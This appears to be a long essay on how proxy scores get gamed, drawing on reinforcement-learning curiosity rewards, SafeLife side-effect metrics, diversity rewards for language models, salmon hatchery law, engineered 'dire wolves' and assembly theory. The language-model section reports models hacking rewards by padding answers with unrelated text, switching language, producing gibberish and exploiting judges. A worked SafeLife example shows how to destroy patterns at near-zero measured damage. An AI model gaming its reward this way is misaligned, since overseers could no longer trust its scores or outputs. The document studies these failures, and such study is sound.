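Su and colleagues' generator is one of several learning systems that researchers have trained or tested on a score for structure. These systems played games or wrote text, and many found shortcuts to a high score without being told to look for them. None controlled land or animals, so their results are evidence about gaps in the measures but can't show what would happen to an ecosystem. Most had nothing to protect, so they could carry out only the first step of a re-description attack, which is raising the score.

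### The noisy television

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for errors in predicting their next observation, so that they would explore what they did not yet understand. As *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts, this soon caused problems in environments with randomness, because an agent can keep mispredicting random events forever. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. The first remedy was to reward agents for reducing their errors instead of for the errors themselves, an early form of compression progress.

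*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested what had been a thought experiment by putting a television in a simulated maze and letting the agent switch it to a random channel. The television interfered with both versions of the agent that the researchers tested. Even an agent with a perfect model can't predict a random event, and its average reward equals the entropy of the event. A television with 32 equally likely channels therefore gives a reward of 5 bits for every button press, while the reward for walking down a corridor shrinks each time.

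One remedy from 2017 ignored everything in the picture that the agent could not affect, but it failed here because the agent held the remote control and caused the noise itself. Another, *random network distillation*, has the agent predict features of the current image instead of the next one, so switching between a few familiar pictures soon stops earning reward. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that an endless supply of new pictures could still trap such an agent forever.

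*Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested this with an agent that carried a television through a maze and could watch white noise at any time. Watching the noise earned the highest reward of the seven moments the researchers compared. This was also true, to a lesser degree, of their own version, which rewards surprises only if they differ from earlier ones. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to rewarding learning progress, so the agent gains nothing from uncertainty that more data cannot reduce. This solves the problem of white noise, but not that of Yudkowsky's encryption device.

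The television gives the agent an easy way to score well on the proxy, since random pictures earn as much reward as real discoveries, or more. The agent lost only time, because nothing in the maze needed protection.

### Visual complexity in a base-building game

Buckley, O'Hare and Collier (2022), in *How to Pick Strawberries Safely*, proposed rewarding an agent for the visual complexity of its surroundings. They hoped the agent would spare the economy and the surrounding ecology, because losing either would make the world simpler. The paper's title refers to Elon Musk's thought experiment about a machine that levels cities to grow more strawberries.

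They measured complexity with an autoencoder, a neural network that here compresses an image to 256 numbers and then tries to reconstruct it from them. The score is the total entropy of the patterns the network computes while compressing the image. They intended it as a practical stand-in for Gell-Mann and Lloyd's effective complexity.

The test used graphics and rules from the strategy game *Tiberian Sun*. In each battle, the agent chose a unit to fight a random enemy. The program drew new buildings and units on the next patch of empty terrain after a win, and cleared the latest patch after a loss. Across 250 training sessions for each reward, agents rewarded for visual complexity learned about as fast as agents that gained a point for every win and lost one for every defeat. Both learned faster than agents rewarded only at the end of an episode.

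A simpler reward, the number of distinct pixel values, worked less well in episodes of 40 battles. But in a second test, where the picture reflected how long the agent could balance a pole, the pixel count worked better than even a direct reward for success. Buckley and colleagues suspect that noise in the count helped the agent explore.

Visual complexity was a proxy for success in this study, and the agents did not attack it. They chose only which unit to send, so they could raise the score only by winning, not by painting the terrain or putting a screen in front of the camera. Buckley and colleagues say the measure suits few environments outside base-building and city-building games, because in most others success doesn't make the picture more complex. The measure would also be a poor guide for conservation, since the score rose as buildings covered undeveloped land.

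They argue that noise would not score highly, because it can't pass through the narrow layer. But their formula adds up entropy and has no term for how well the network reconstructs the image. An agent that could alter the picture might therefore find that noise scores higher than any base.

### Destroying and rebuilding patterns in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, placed agents in a grid of cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies, and every other cell stays as it is. An agent walks around adding and removing living cells. It earns three points for each cell it adds in a marked area and one for each red cell it removes. Green patterns don't affect its reward, and the researchers measure how much it damages them.

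To do this, they run the grid for 1,000 more steps after the agent has finished, and compare the result with a copy of the grid in which the agent never acted. The density at each position is the share of those 1,000 states in which it holds a green cell. The damage score is the *earth-mover distance* between the two sets of densities, meaning the lowest total cost of turning one into the other. Moving a cell by $\Delta x$ costs

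$$d(\Delta x)=\tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\|\Delta x\|_1\right),$$

where $\|\Delta x\|_1$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps. Adding or removing a cell costs 1.

The following example uses these rules but is not from the paper. Suppose the agent finds a block of four green cells that would stay unchanged if left alone. Removing the block gives a damage score of 4. If the agent instead removes one corner and steps away, the empty corner has exactly three living neighbours, so a new cell appears there. The new cell is green because new cells inherit the colour of most of their parents. If the agent does this to each corner in turn, none of the original cells is left, but the damage score is zero because the formula compares only what happens after the agent has finished.

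The agent can also turn the block into a different pattern. It adds one cell, marked `+`, diagonally next to the block. Within a step or two, the added cell and the nearest cell of the block die under the rules, and two new green cells appear. The agent then removes the bottom right corner, which leaves a stable ring.

```
block        added cell     result         ring
. . .        + . .          . # .          . # .
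. # #        . # #          # . #          # . #
. # #        . # #          . # #          . # .
```

Two of the ring's cells are in positions that the block also occupied. The lowest-scoring way to account for the other two is to move one cell one step and another three steps, which gives $\tanh(0.2)+\tanh(0.6)=0.73$, or 18 percent of the score for removing the block. If the agent replaced the corners first, it has destroyed both the original cells and their arrangement, and the score is still only 0.73.

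The agents in the experiments had no reason to try this, because Wainwright and Eckersley used the damage score only for testing. They trained some agents with a simpler penalty of $\lambda$ for each cell that differed from its starting state. This penalty worked to some extent on grids that would otherwise have stayed still. When the task was to add cells, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 reduced the damage to green patterns from 35 to 21 percent of the maximum, but also reduced the share of the task completed from 48 to 42 percent.

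The penalty increased damage on grids with *spawners*, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. Without the penalty, agents whose task was to remove cells scored 0.09 for damage to the yellow patterns, about what random variation alone would produce. With $\lambda=0.5$ they scored 0.91, because they destroyed new growth to bring the grid closer to its starting state.

Of the experiments described here, this comes closest to an agent destroying living things for a score. But the agents did not need to re-describe anything, because the penalty counted natural growth as damage. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later tried a different approach on the same grids, in which the agent has to preserve its ability to earn an auxiliary reward.

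### Diversity rewards for language models

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, tends to make language models repeat a few answers. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adding rewards for diversity.

In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked models 100 times each to recommend a city. A model trained only for quality named Tokyo 97 times. They trained another model with an added reward for the average distance between its answers' *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a network assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. This model named New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times, because two groups of answers that are far apart are enough for a high average distance.

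Their preferred reward was based on the volume that the embeddings span, which is close to zero if the answers form only two tight groups. It produced 11 cities instead of four, but the answers were still uneven, and the effective number of cities (the Hill number of order 2) rose only from 2.6 to 3.4.

The same reward failed on school mathematics when the team combined it with a reward for the correct final answer. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add unrelated text. After working out how many coins a girl had, for example, it added a problem about powers of five. The team then reduced the diversity reward for responses that had little to do with the question. The model switched to irrelevant text that looked related, such as a question about Bobby's dog after one about Bobby's lunch breaks. The padding stopped only when a second model judged the quality of the whole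 response.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a cruder reward, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer to the same question. On competition mathematics, the model often got this reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. It solved 22.5 percent of problems on the first attempt, compared with 23.4 percent for a model trained without a diversity reward.

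These models changed their wording without necessarily changing their methods. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that small rewrites, such as changing $y=mx+b$ to $mx-y+b=0$, could make two solutions with the same method look further apart than two with different methods. This is splitting by wording, since one method then scores as several. They then used the language model GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions by method. The table shows the average number of methods in 16 correct solutions, for models with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

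| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Reward for correct answers | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Added reward for varied embeddings | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| Added reward for varied wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Added reward for varied equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

For the larger model, each diversity reward left fewer methods than training without one. Training preserved the kind of diversity that each reward measured, but the wider variety it was meant to encourage shrank, so this result fits the definition of a re-description attack better than those of the other experiments. The results for the smaller model are less clear, since two of the three rewards helped slightly. Ordinary training on correct answers also reduced the number of methods, so the diversity rewards can't account for the whole decline.

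*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) rewards models for varied wording and equations. To try to prevent cheating, it caps the diversity reward and gives it only for correct answers. This keeps a model from sacrificing correct answers for variety, but a correct answer in new words still earns the reward.

Rewarding distance in meaning can also produce nonsense. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three language models talk among themselves for up to 1,000 rounds. The models' vocabulary kept growing, but the range of meanings stayed narrow. The team tried 13 remedies, and only one significantly increased the diversity between separate conversations. It used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for moving away in meaning from earlier messages.

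The transcripts, however, had turned into gibberish, with "next step" recurring in Chinese and English among fragments of code. Each conversation repeated different gibberish, so the conversations' embeddings were far apart. Within each conversation, the meaning shifted sharply at the start, but the team found no clear evidence that it kept broadening.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) guards against such output by rewarding diversity only in answers above a quality threshold and by penalizing excessive length and use of the wrong language. But by default it measures diversity by the distance between embeddings, which rewording can increase.

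A model may also be able to earn a diversity reward by mislabelling its own output. In *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026), a model labels each solution with a strategy and earns a bonus for correct solutions that use rare strategies. It could collect the bonus by putting a rare label on its usual solution. The designers therefore check each label against the solution. Mislabelled solutions earn no diversity bonus and don't count towards a strategy's rarity. The checks are simple rules, so a model might still pass them by adding superficial signs of the labelled strategy.

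### Learned judges of interestingness

Because formulas are easy to satisfy, a natural remedy is to ask people what is new or interesting, or to train a model on their answers. People notice things that word counts miss. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers made 8,618 annotations of passages by people and AI models. About 91 percent of the expressions in the top quarter for unusual word sequences did not strike the experts as creative. Novelty ratings from a language model agreed with expert preferences better than a measure based on word sequences did.

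Li and colleagues trained a classifier on people's judgements of whether two answers were equivalent, used it to score diversity, and rewarded their model for that score multiplied by a quality score. On a benchmark of varied answers, the model averaged 5.49 distinct answers per question, against 3.59 with the reward for four-word sequences and 2.08 with quality training alone. The researchers who collected the human judgements also made the benchmark, so it may have the same blind spots as the reward.

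The evidence from the mathematics results is more independent, because a program checked the answers. With 128 attempts at each problem, the model trained for diversity solved 61 percent of the problems, compared with 53 percent for the model trained only on correct answers.

One of the team's examples is harder to assess. A user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, with no explanation. Before the training, the model answered "Amazon" all four times. Afterwards it named three different shops in four answers, but each answer included a paragraph of reasons.

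A judge that measures diversity well may still make a poor reward. Lee and colleagues' language-model judge agreed with the human labels on 85 percent of solution pairs, while human annotators agreed with each other on 80 percent. But when the team trained a model with this judge as the reward, the model exploited the judge's preferences instead of using a wider range of methods.

Models that judge creative writing have similar weaknesses. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that reward models often favour long answers and answers that end with an explanation or praise of their own content. The trained model's added explanations had an average length of 417 when the judge gave a single score, compared with 58 when it generated a written assessment. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) also argues for judges that explain their verdicts, because general-purpose language models can be unreliable and biased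 when they assess stories.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties during training as the model finds new tricks. In creative writing, the first penalty came at step 10, for dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself or goes in circles. Penalties for garbled text and excessive length followed at steps 15 and 25. A later penalty targeted stories of more than 2,500 words with one epilogue after another. Correcting a judge this way works for stories because a bad draft can be thrown away, but if an authority added a penalty for draining a fen only after an agent had drained it, it would be too late to save the fen.

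## Hatchery salmon and engineered wolves: membership by descent or by likeness

A penalty imposed after an extinction can't bring the species back, so a conservation law must define in advance which animals belong to a protected group. This question was central to two American disputes. In one, courts had to decide whether salmon reared in hatchery tanks, which descend from the protected population, count towards the survival of a wild run. In the other, a company edited the cells of grey wolves and announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out near the end of the last ice age. The edited wolves resemble dire wolves but don't descend from them.

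### Which salmon the law protects

Pacific salmon hatch in rivers, spend some years in the ocean and return to their native streams to spawn and die. Steelhead, close relatives that can spawn more than once, make the same journey. Dams, logging and building have damaged many of these rivers. According to AP's *Judge orders changes to Columbia and Snake river dam operations* (2026), the Columbia basin once had at least 16 stocks of salmon and steelhead, of which four are extinct and seven are endangered or threatened.

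Hatcheries replace some of the missing fish. Their staff catch returning adults, kill the females for their eggs, fertilise the eggs and rear the young in tanks before releasing them. Many of the survivors return to the hatchery as adults, but some stray and spawn in the river alongside wild fish.

The US Endangered Species Act covers species, subspecies and any "distinct population segment" of a vertebrate species, a term that Congress left undefined. In 1991 the National Marine Fisheries Service, the federal agency responsible for salmon, decided that a group of salmon would qualify if it was an *evolutionarily significant unit*, meaning that it breeds largely in isolation from other populations and forms an important part of the species' evolutionary legacy. The agency judges isolation from the movements of tagged fish, genetic differences and natural barriers. A group meets the legacy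 criterion if its extinction would be a significant loss to the species' ecological or genetic diversity.

A hatchery stock bred from local wild fish can belong to the same unit as those fish. The agency accepted this in 1993, but said it would normally list only the wild fish as endangered or threatened. It would list a hatchery stock only if the unit's recovery depended on that stock.

### The Oregon coho ruling

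The agency applied this policy to coho salmon on the Oregon coast in 1998. It found that nine hatchery stocks belonged to the unit, but listed only the fish born in the wild. The Alsea Valley Alliance sued. Hogan (2001), in *Alsea Valley Alliance v. Evans*, struck down the listing because the Act lets the agency list a species, a subspecies or a distinct population segment, but not part of one.

The two kinds of coho shared rivers and seasonal runs, and they interbred. Hatchery fish made up as much as 87 percent of the coho spawning in the wild. Their offspring counted as wild, so a fish could lack the protection its young had. Hogan thought it arbitrary to protect only one of "two genetically identical coho salmon swimming side-by-side". This was an exaggeration, since individual salmon differ genetically, but the agency had put both kinds of fish in one unit. Hogan also doubted that the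 agency could define the hatchery fish as a separate segment, because fish that interbreed in the same streams are hardly isolated.

The ruling was a reasonable reading of the statute, but it created a risk like the one in the pond, where a registrar could hide the loss of the newts by merging them with the frogs. If hatchery and wild fish must be listed together or not at all, plentiful hatchery fish might keep a failing wild run off the list. This did not happen to the Oregon coast coho, which the agency listed as threatened again in February 2008 (National Marine Fisheries Service 2008).

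### A steady total with failing spawning

The total can mislead. Suppose 10,000 wild steelhead spawn in a river, and each leaves an average of one offspring that returns as an adult, until a new dam cuts that average to 0.3. A hatchery then releases enough young fish to keep 10,000 adults on the spawning grounds in every generation.

| Generation | River-born adults, no hatchery | River-born adults, with hatchery | Hatchery adults | Total with hatchery |
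|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dam | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| First | 3,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Second | 900 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Third | 270 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

The run would never fall below a floor of 10,000 adults, although the river can no longer sustain it. Counting only river-born fish is of limited help. Their number falls once and then stays at 3,000, because the offspring of hatchery fish also count as river-born. If the hatchery closed, the run would shrink to 3,000 in the next generation, then to 900 and 270. The actual collapse might be slower, since the remaining fish would compete less for food and space. Only the replacement rate, the number of returning offspring per spawner, shows that the river can't sustain the run.

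### The upper Columbia steelhead

The agency revised its policy after the Oregon ruling. Under the version it published in the Federal Register (2005), a hatchery stock belongs to a unit if its genetic divergence from the local wild fish is no greater than the divergence found within the unit. The agency must list such a stock along with the wild fish. It judges the unit as a whole by its abundance, productivity, genetic diversity and geographic spread, but it considers hatchery fish only "in the context of their contributions to conserving natural self-sustaining populations".

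Many people had read the draft policy as allowing the agency to call a unit healthy even if every salmon in it lived in a hatchery. The agency answered that this would not satisfy the purposes of the Act, and changed the wording. Of the four outside experts who commented, two thought hatchery fish inherently different and wanted to exclude them from the units, and two accepted them but wanted more emphasis on wild populations. Legal Planet's *Time for NMFS to lead on hatcheries* (2009) later called the final wording vague.

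The steelhead of the upper Columbia River were an early test. The National Marine Fisheries Service listed them as endangered in 1997 and moved them to the less serious category of threatened in 2006. Its *Endangered and Threatened Species* (2006) reports that the average number of adults passing Priest Rapids Dam each year rose from 7,800 in 1992–1996 to 12,900 in 1996–2001. Between 70 and 90 percent of the returning adults came from hatcheries. In 1998 the agency's scientists had estimated the replacement rate of fish spawning in the river at 0.25 to 0.30, and they found no evidence that it had appreciably improved.

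The number of river-born fish at the dam had also risen, from 1,040 to 2,200 a year. An increase would be expected if more hatchery fish were spawning in the river, though good years at sea could also cause one. The populations were still at only 14 to 30 percent of their interim recovery targets.

A slight majority of the scientific panel thought the wild part of the unit was in danger of extinction. A second group then considered six hatchery programmes and concluded that they had made extinction less imminent. The agency relied on this conclusion when it changed the listing, but admitted that the programmes' longer-term contribution was uncertain.

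Trout Unlimited, an anglers' conservation group, challenged the change and asked for separate units for hatchery and wild fish. Builders' associations instead wanted every fish in a unit treated equally. In 2007, a district judge sided with Trout Unlimited on the change of status. Earthjustice's *Judge*, an environmental law group's account of the ruling, quotes the salmon scientist Jim Lichatowich as saying that hatchery fish should never be an excuse for protecting wild salmon and their habitat less.

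The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that part of the decision. O'Scannlain (2009), in *Trout Unlimited v. Lohn*, agreed that the Act's main goal is to preserve populations that can survive in the wild. But he held that the agency first defines the unit, without asking whether hatchery fish threaten wild ones. It then judges the unit's risk of extinction, and may treat the two kinds of fish differently when it does. By the same reasoning, the court rejected the builders' argument, because the Oregon ruling had only forbidden the agency to list part of a unit.

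Separating the two steps protects well against re-description because it discourages an agency from redrawing a unit to get the status it wants. The agency still has much discretion in the second step, when it decides how far hatchery fish reduce the risk. The court deferred to the agency on conflicting scientific evidence, so its decision is weak evidence of whether the steelhead were recovering.

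By 2015–2019, the average number of river-born spawners had fallen by 28 to 63 percent, depending on the population, according to National Marine Fisheries Service (2023). In the Okanogan, one of the four river basins in the unit, Okanogan Basin Monitoring and Evaluation Program's *OBMEP 2022 Annual Report* estimates that 203 hatchery fish and 111 river-born fish spawned in 2022. Both the total and the river-born count were the lowest since the current records began in 2005. Hatcheries had kept the population alive but hadn't kept even the total from falling. Dams and conditions at sea also affect the fish, so these counts don't show that the hatcheries caused the decline. In August 2022 the agency kept the steelhead listed as threatened, and NOAA Fisheries' *Interior Columbia and Snake River Salmon and Steelhead Maintain Listing Status* (2022) recommends changes to hatchery practices and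 better passage through the dams.

### How hatchery fish differ from wild fish

Hatcheries are very good at producing adult fish. Grant PUD's *Priest Rapids Hatchery Monitoring and Evaluation Annual Report* (2022), from a public utility that owns dams on the Columbia, gives adult recruitment rates, roughly the number of adult offspring per parent, for autumn-run Chinook salmon from the 2015 spawning season. The rate was 9.69 for the hatchery and 0.69 for fish that spawned in the nearby river.

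Hatchery tanks protect eggs from floods and young fish from predators, so fish that would die in a river live to breed. In 2007 Hitoshi Araki, Becky Cooper and Michael Blouin used DNA parentage tests on steelhead in Oregon's Hood River and reported that reproductive success in the wild fell by about 40 percent for each generation of ancestors reared in captivity. In 2016 Mark Christie and colleagues reported that the offspring of wild steelhead and those of first-generation hatchery steelhead differed in the activity of 723 genes, although both groups had grown up in the same conditions.

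The result depends on how people run the hatchery. Maureen Hess and colleagues found in 2012 that an Idaho programme which bred only from local wild Chinook had increased the population with little sign of reduced fitness. Such programmes offer the best case for counting hatchery fish, because the fish carry the population's genes and can keep a run alive while people repair its river. They can also recolonise streams that have lost their salmon.

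Evidence that hatcheries restore wild runs is weaker. Grant PUD's *PUDs Spring Chinook Hatchery Comprehensive Report* (2023) found that releases had not measurably improved the abundance or productivity of river-born spring Chinook in the upper Columbia, compared with populations elsewhere that received no hatchery fish. The 2005 policy mostly claims short-term benefits. *A Means to Conserve?*, a law review article, warns that captive rearing may do more harm than good if it replaces wild animals with genetically similar ones that look and behave differently.

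A genetic test can miss this difference. Geneticists commonly compare stocks using DNA markers that trace ancestry, and a few generations in tanks may barely alter these markers even if the fish have become worse at living in a river. Hatcheries therefore often mark their fish by clipping the adipose fin, a small fin near the tail. Under the rules that the Ninth Circuit reviewed, anglers could keep clipped fish from threatened units but not fish with the fin intact. The mark lasts only one generation because the offspring of clipped fish grow a complete fin.

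### The dire wolf announcement

In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company, presented three young animals as dire wolves. NDTV's *Dire Wolves Brought Back From Extinction Hunting As A Pack* reports 20 genetic edits across 14 genes, chosen to reproduce traits such as thick white fur, a broad head and a heavy build. The company's scientists made the edits in grey wolf cells, transferred the nuclei into dog eggs and used dogs as surrogate mothers. They had reconstructed dire wolf DNA from fossils, but the company says only 15 of the edits copied dire wolf variants.

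The evolutionary biologist Coyne (2026), in *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux “dire wolves”*, puts the difference between the two species at 12 million DNA bases. If each edit changed a single base, the company altered one in every 600,000 of those differences. Most differences in DNA have little effect on an animal and a few can change its appearance greatly, so the number of edits doesn't settle the matter. But nobody knows which of the remaining differences affected a dire wolf's digestion, immune system or behaviour.

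Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, defended the name with the *morphological species concept*, which classifies organisms by their form. She argued that if the animals look like dire wolves, they are dire wolves. The argument has some force because palaeontologists classify most fossils this way, as they have no DNA and can't watch the animals breed. But a shared skeleton in fossils is evidence of shared ancestry, and it stops being evidence once someone has engineered the resemblance. Colossal also chose which traits to copy, much as the registrar chose the similarity table.

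In May 2025 Shapiro described the animals as grey wolves with 20 edits and said that nobody could recreate an extinct species exactly, but the company kept the name.

In the same month as the announcement, the IUCN's canid specialists concluded that the animals were neither dire wolves nor *proxies* for them. The IUCN's 2016 guidelines use "proxy" for a substitute that represents an extinct form in some respect, such as appearance, behaviour or ecology, and say that the purpose of making one should be to restore ecological functions. The specialists added that a lookalike does not change the extinct species' status and might put living species such as the grey wolf at risk.

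Doug Burgum, the US Secretary of the Interior, wrote that the country should celebrate removals from the endangered species list instead of additions, and that "de-extinction" technology could help to make the list unnecessary. He told his department's staff that anyone in anguish about losing a species could now call Colossal. These remarks changed no rule, but they suggest how a re-description attack could work. Suppose the government accepted any rhinoceros with the visible traits of the northern white rhinoceros as a member of that subspecies. A company could then edit southern white rhinoceros embryos to have those traits, and an official could record a recovery after the last northern white rhinoceros had died.

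The government did weaken the Act in 2026, though the available reports don't connect this with de-extinction. Grist's *Trump is gutting the Endangered Species Act* reports that destroying the habitat of a listed species would no longer bring federal penalties. *Tribes, environmental groups sue over ESA rule change* (Ford, 2026) reports that Native American tribes and environmental groups in Washington State sued in July over changes to the Act's rules. Under such rules, an animal bred in a laboratory or a hatchery is a particularly poor substitute for a wild one, because it may have no habitat to go to.

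### Restoring an ecological role

A substitute can be valuable without belonging to the lost species. Giant tortoises ate fruit and spread seeds on Mauritius until people wiped them out. Since 2000, conservationists have kept giant tortoises from Aldabra, another island in the Indian Ocean, on a small island off the Mauritian coast. These tortoises fill part of the old role by spreading the seeds of a native ebony tree, which justifies keeping them there even if nobody calls them Mauritian tortoises.

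Colossal's wolves don't yet have a comparable role. In early 2026 the company showed film of them hunting as a pack, but its head of animal care, Matt James, said they were better at hunting than at killing and had brought back a live rabbit. They had no wild parents to learn from, and many of the large animals that dire wolves hunted are extinct. James also said these wolves were not meant for release, according to Ta Nea's *Dire wolves* (2026).

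On 1 December 2026 the company announced two more pups, Baer and Ghost, bringing the total to five. The Straits Times' *US biotech firm announces birth of two more dire wolves* (2026) reports the company's statement that the new pups add genetic diversity to the pack. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of 'Dire Wolves' Reveals About the Future* (2026) explains that the animals live on a guarded reserve at a secret location, partly because it is unclear what would happen if they roamed free. Five healthy animals are evidence that the editing and cloning work, but not evidence about whether they are dire wolves.

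### Why neither test is enough

If descent alone decides membership, the hatchery steelhead count in full, even when their wild relatives are failing to replace themselves. The engineered wolf counts as a dire wolf if membership depends on likeness in chosen traits, although it descends from grey wolves, whose lineage split from the dire wolf's millions of years ago. Measured by Faith's phylogenetic diversity, the company has recovered almost none of the branch that ended with the last dire wolf.

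Defining membership by descent excludes some substitutes. Law360's *Judge Bars Oregon Steelhead Stocking In North Santiam River* reports that a federal judge ordered Oregon to stop releasing non-native summer steelhead into the river until the fisheries agency corrected its assessment of the harm to native winter steelhead. The two look much alike but come from different stocks. This definition needs a cut-off, however, because even grey wolves and dire wolves share a distant ancestor.

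Requiring both descent and likeness would exclude the engineered wolf but not the hatchery steelhead, which come from the local population and look like it. An authority would also have to test whether the animals can sustain themselves where they live. For salmon, it could require descent from the local run and an average of at least one returning adult per spawner over several generations. The upper Columbia steelhead would have failed this test by a wide margin in 1998, regardless of how many fish were counted at the dam.

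The authority should not stop hatchery releases to see whether the run survives, since that could destroy it. It can instead take DNA from the adults that spawn in the river and later from the returning fish, and match offspring to parents while the releases continue. A floor on replacement would still accept a population that had lost some of its local adaptations. According to the 2005 policy document, many older hatcheries altered the timing of salmon runs and moved stocks between rivers. If a river had lost its late-running fish and the early ones multiplied, the run could meet the floor with no late-running salmon.

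## Assembly index: reading an object's history from its structure

The chemist Lee Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues developed *assembly theory* to try to infer from an object's structure that selection produced it. They want to use it to look for life on other planets, where organisms may have no DNA to record their ancestry. Logical depth has a similar aim but counts steps of computation, while assembly theory counts the steps needed to put an object together.

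### Counting joins

Suppose a builder starts with a supply of basic parts, joins two pieces at a time, and can reuse anything already built as often as needed. The *assembly index* is the smallest number of joins that produces the object. Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Assembly Spaces*, use the word "abracadabra" as an example. The parts are letters, and a join puts one string after another. One of the shortest ways to build the word is:

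1. a + b = ab
2. ab + r = abr
3. abr + a = abra
4. abra + c = abrac
5. abrac + a = abraca
6. abraca + d = abracad
7. abracad + abra = abracadabra

The index is 7. Adding one letter at a time would take 10 joins, but the last step saves three by reusing "abra".

For molecules, the parts are chemical bonds between atoms other than hydrogen, and a join merges matching atoms from two pieces. Cyclopentane is a ring of five carbon atoms with five identical bonds. Joining two bonds makes a two-bond chain, joining two of these chains makes a four-bond chain, and joining a fifth bond closes the ring, so the assembly index is 3.

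A molecule with $N$ bonds has an assembly index between $\log_2 N$ and $N-1$. A regular chain of 64 bonds needs only six joins, because each join can double the chain's length, so a molecule can be large and still have a low index.

### Why copies matter

A high index is not enough to show selection. A landslide leaves a heap of stones that would take a great many joins to reproduce exactly, but no landslide makes 10,000 identical heaps. The theory therefore also uses the *copy number*, the number of identical objects in a sample. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, combine the two in a quantity called Assembly:

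$$A=\sum_i e^{a_i}\,\frac{n_i-1}{N}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the assembly index of the $i$-th kind of object, $n_i$ is its copy number, and $N$ is the total number of objects. An object with no duplicate contributes nothing. An extra join multiplies a kind's contribution by about 2.7, and doubling its copy number roughly doubles the contribution.

In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021) used a computer model to estimate how often undirected chemistry would produce a given molecule. They generated 3 million branching trees of possible joins, with some joins up to 10,000 times as likely as others, and calculated the probability of the most likely path at each length. For an index between 15 and 20, the chance was about one in $10^{23}$, far too low for any instrument to detect the molecule.

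### The 2021 experiment

The team then looked for a way to measure the index in a laboratory. A tandem mass spectrometer selects one kind of molecule, breaks it up and records a peak for each fragment mass. Molecules with a high index should produce many different fragments. Across more than 100 known molecules, the number of peaks had a correlation of 0.89 with the calculated index.

The researchers used this relationship to estimate the index of molecules they had not identified. They tested bacteria, yeast, beer, whisky, quartz, granite, coal, mixtures from origin-of-life experiments, and samples whose origin they did not know at the time, including a piece of the Murchison meteorite. Only samples from living things had molecules with an index above about 15. Some whisky and a bay sediment scored lower, although organisms had helped to make both. A low score is therefore no evidence against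 life, and the proponents claim only that a high score is evidence for it.

The 2021 threshold depends on which lifeless samples the team chose, so other samples could raise it. In the newest experimental work, *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a machine-learning model to predict the index from simpler spectra, like those that planned missions to Titan and Europa would record. This could make the index easier to measure on another world, but the study still relies on the 2021 threshold and does not test whether other lifeless samples would raise it.

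### Minerals above the threshold

In *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* (2024), Hazen, Burns and colleagues looked for lifeless counterexamples among minerals. They studied clusters of atoms thought to form in water or molten rock before a crystal grows, and left out whole crystals because these are continuous structures without countable copies. The table gives their results beside those for two amino acids. The 2021 experiment used the first method, which gives an upper bound.

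| Molecule or mineral cluster | Upper-bound method | Exact method |
|---|---|---|
| Asparagine (amino acid) | 7 | 6 |
| Tryptophan (amino acid) | 12 | 11 |
| Tourmaline cluster | 14 | 11 |
| Vanarsite cluster | 16 | 11 |
| Paddlewheelite cluster | 17 | 13 |
| Ewingite cluster | 20 | 18 |
| Ilmajokite cluster | 21 | 18 |

The clusters in ewingite and ilmajokite have assembly indices above 15 by either method. Ewingite exists on Earth partly because of oxygen from photosynthesis, but Hazen and colleagues argue that sunlight could also oxidise the surface of a lifeless planet.

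In *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life*, Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024) replied that the threshold applies only to organic molecules with covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. They also objected that nobody had measured the clusters' indices. In solution, these charged clusters form so many combinations that counting identical copies may be impossible.

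In *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required’* (2024), Hazen and colleagues answered that the bonds in question are largely covalent, and that crystals up to a millimetre across suggest the original solution held at least a billion copies of each cluster. They accepted part of the theory, because the clusters seem to have a limit below 25, which some biological molecules greatly exceed. But they argued that if the theory covers only organic molecules, it can't be the sole basis for a test that makes no assumptions about alien chemistry.

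If the calculations are right, the minerals rule out 15 as a universal threshold but not as a threshold for organic molecules. A threshold for organic molecules alone is narrower than the original proposal, which Marshall and colleagues expected to work whatever elements an organism was made of. Siebert and colleagues now expect a separate threshold for each kind of material, and acknowledge that nobody has validated one for minerals or atmospheres.

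### Is the index a compression method?

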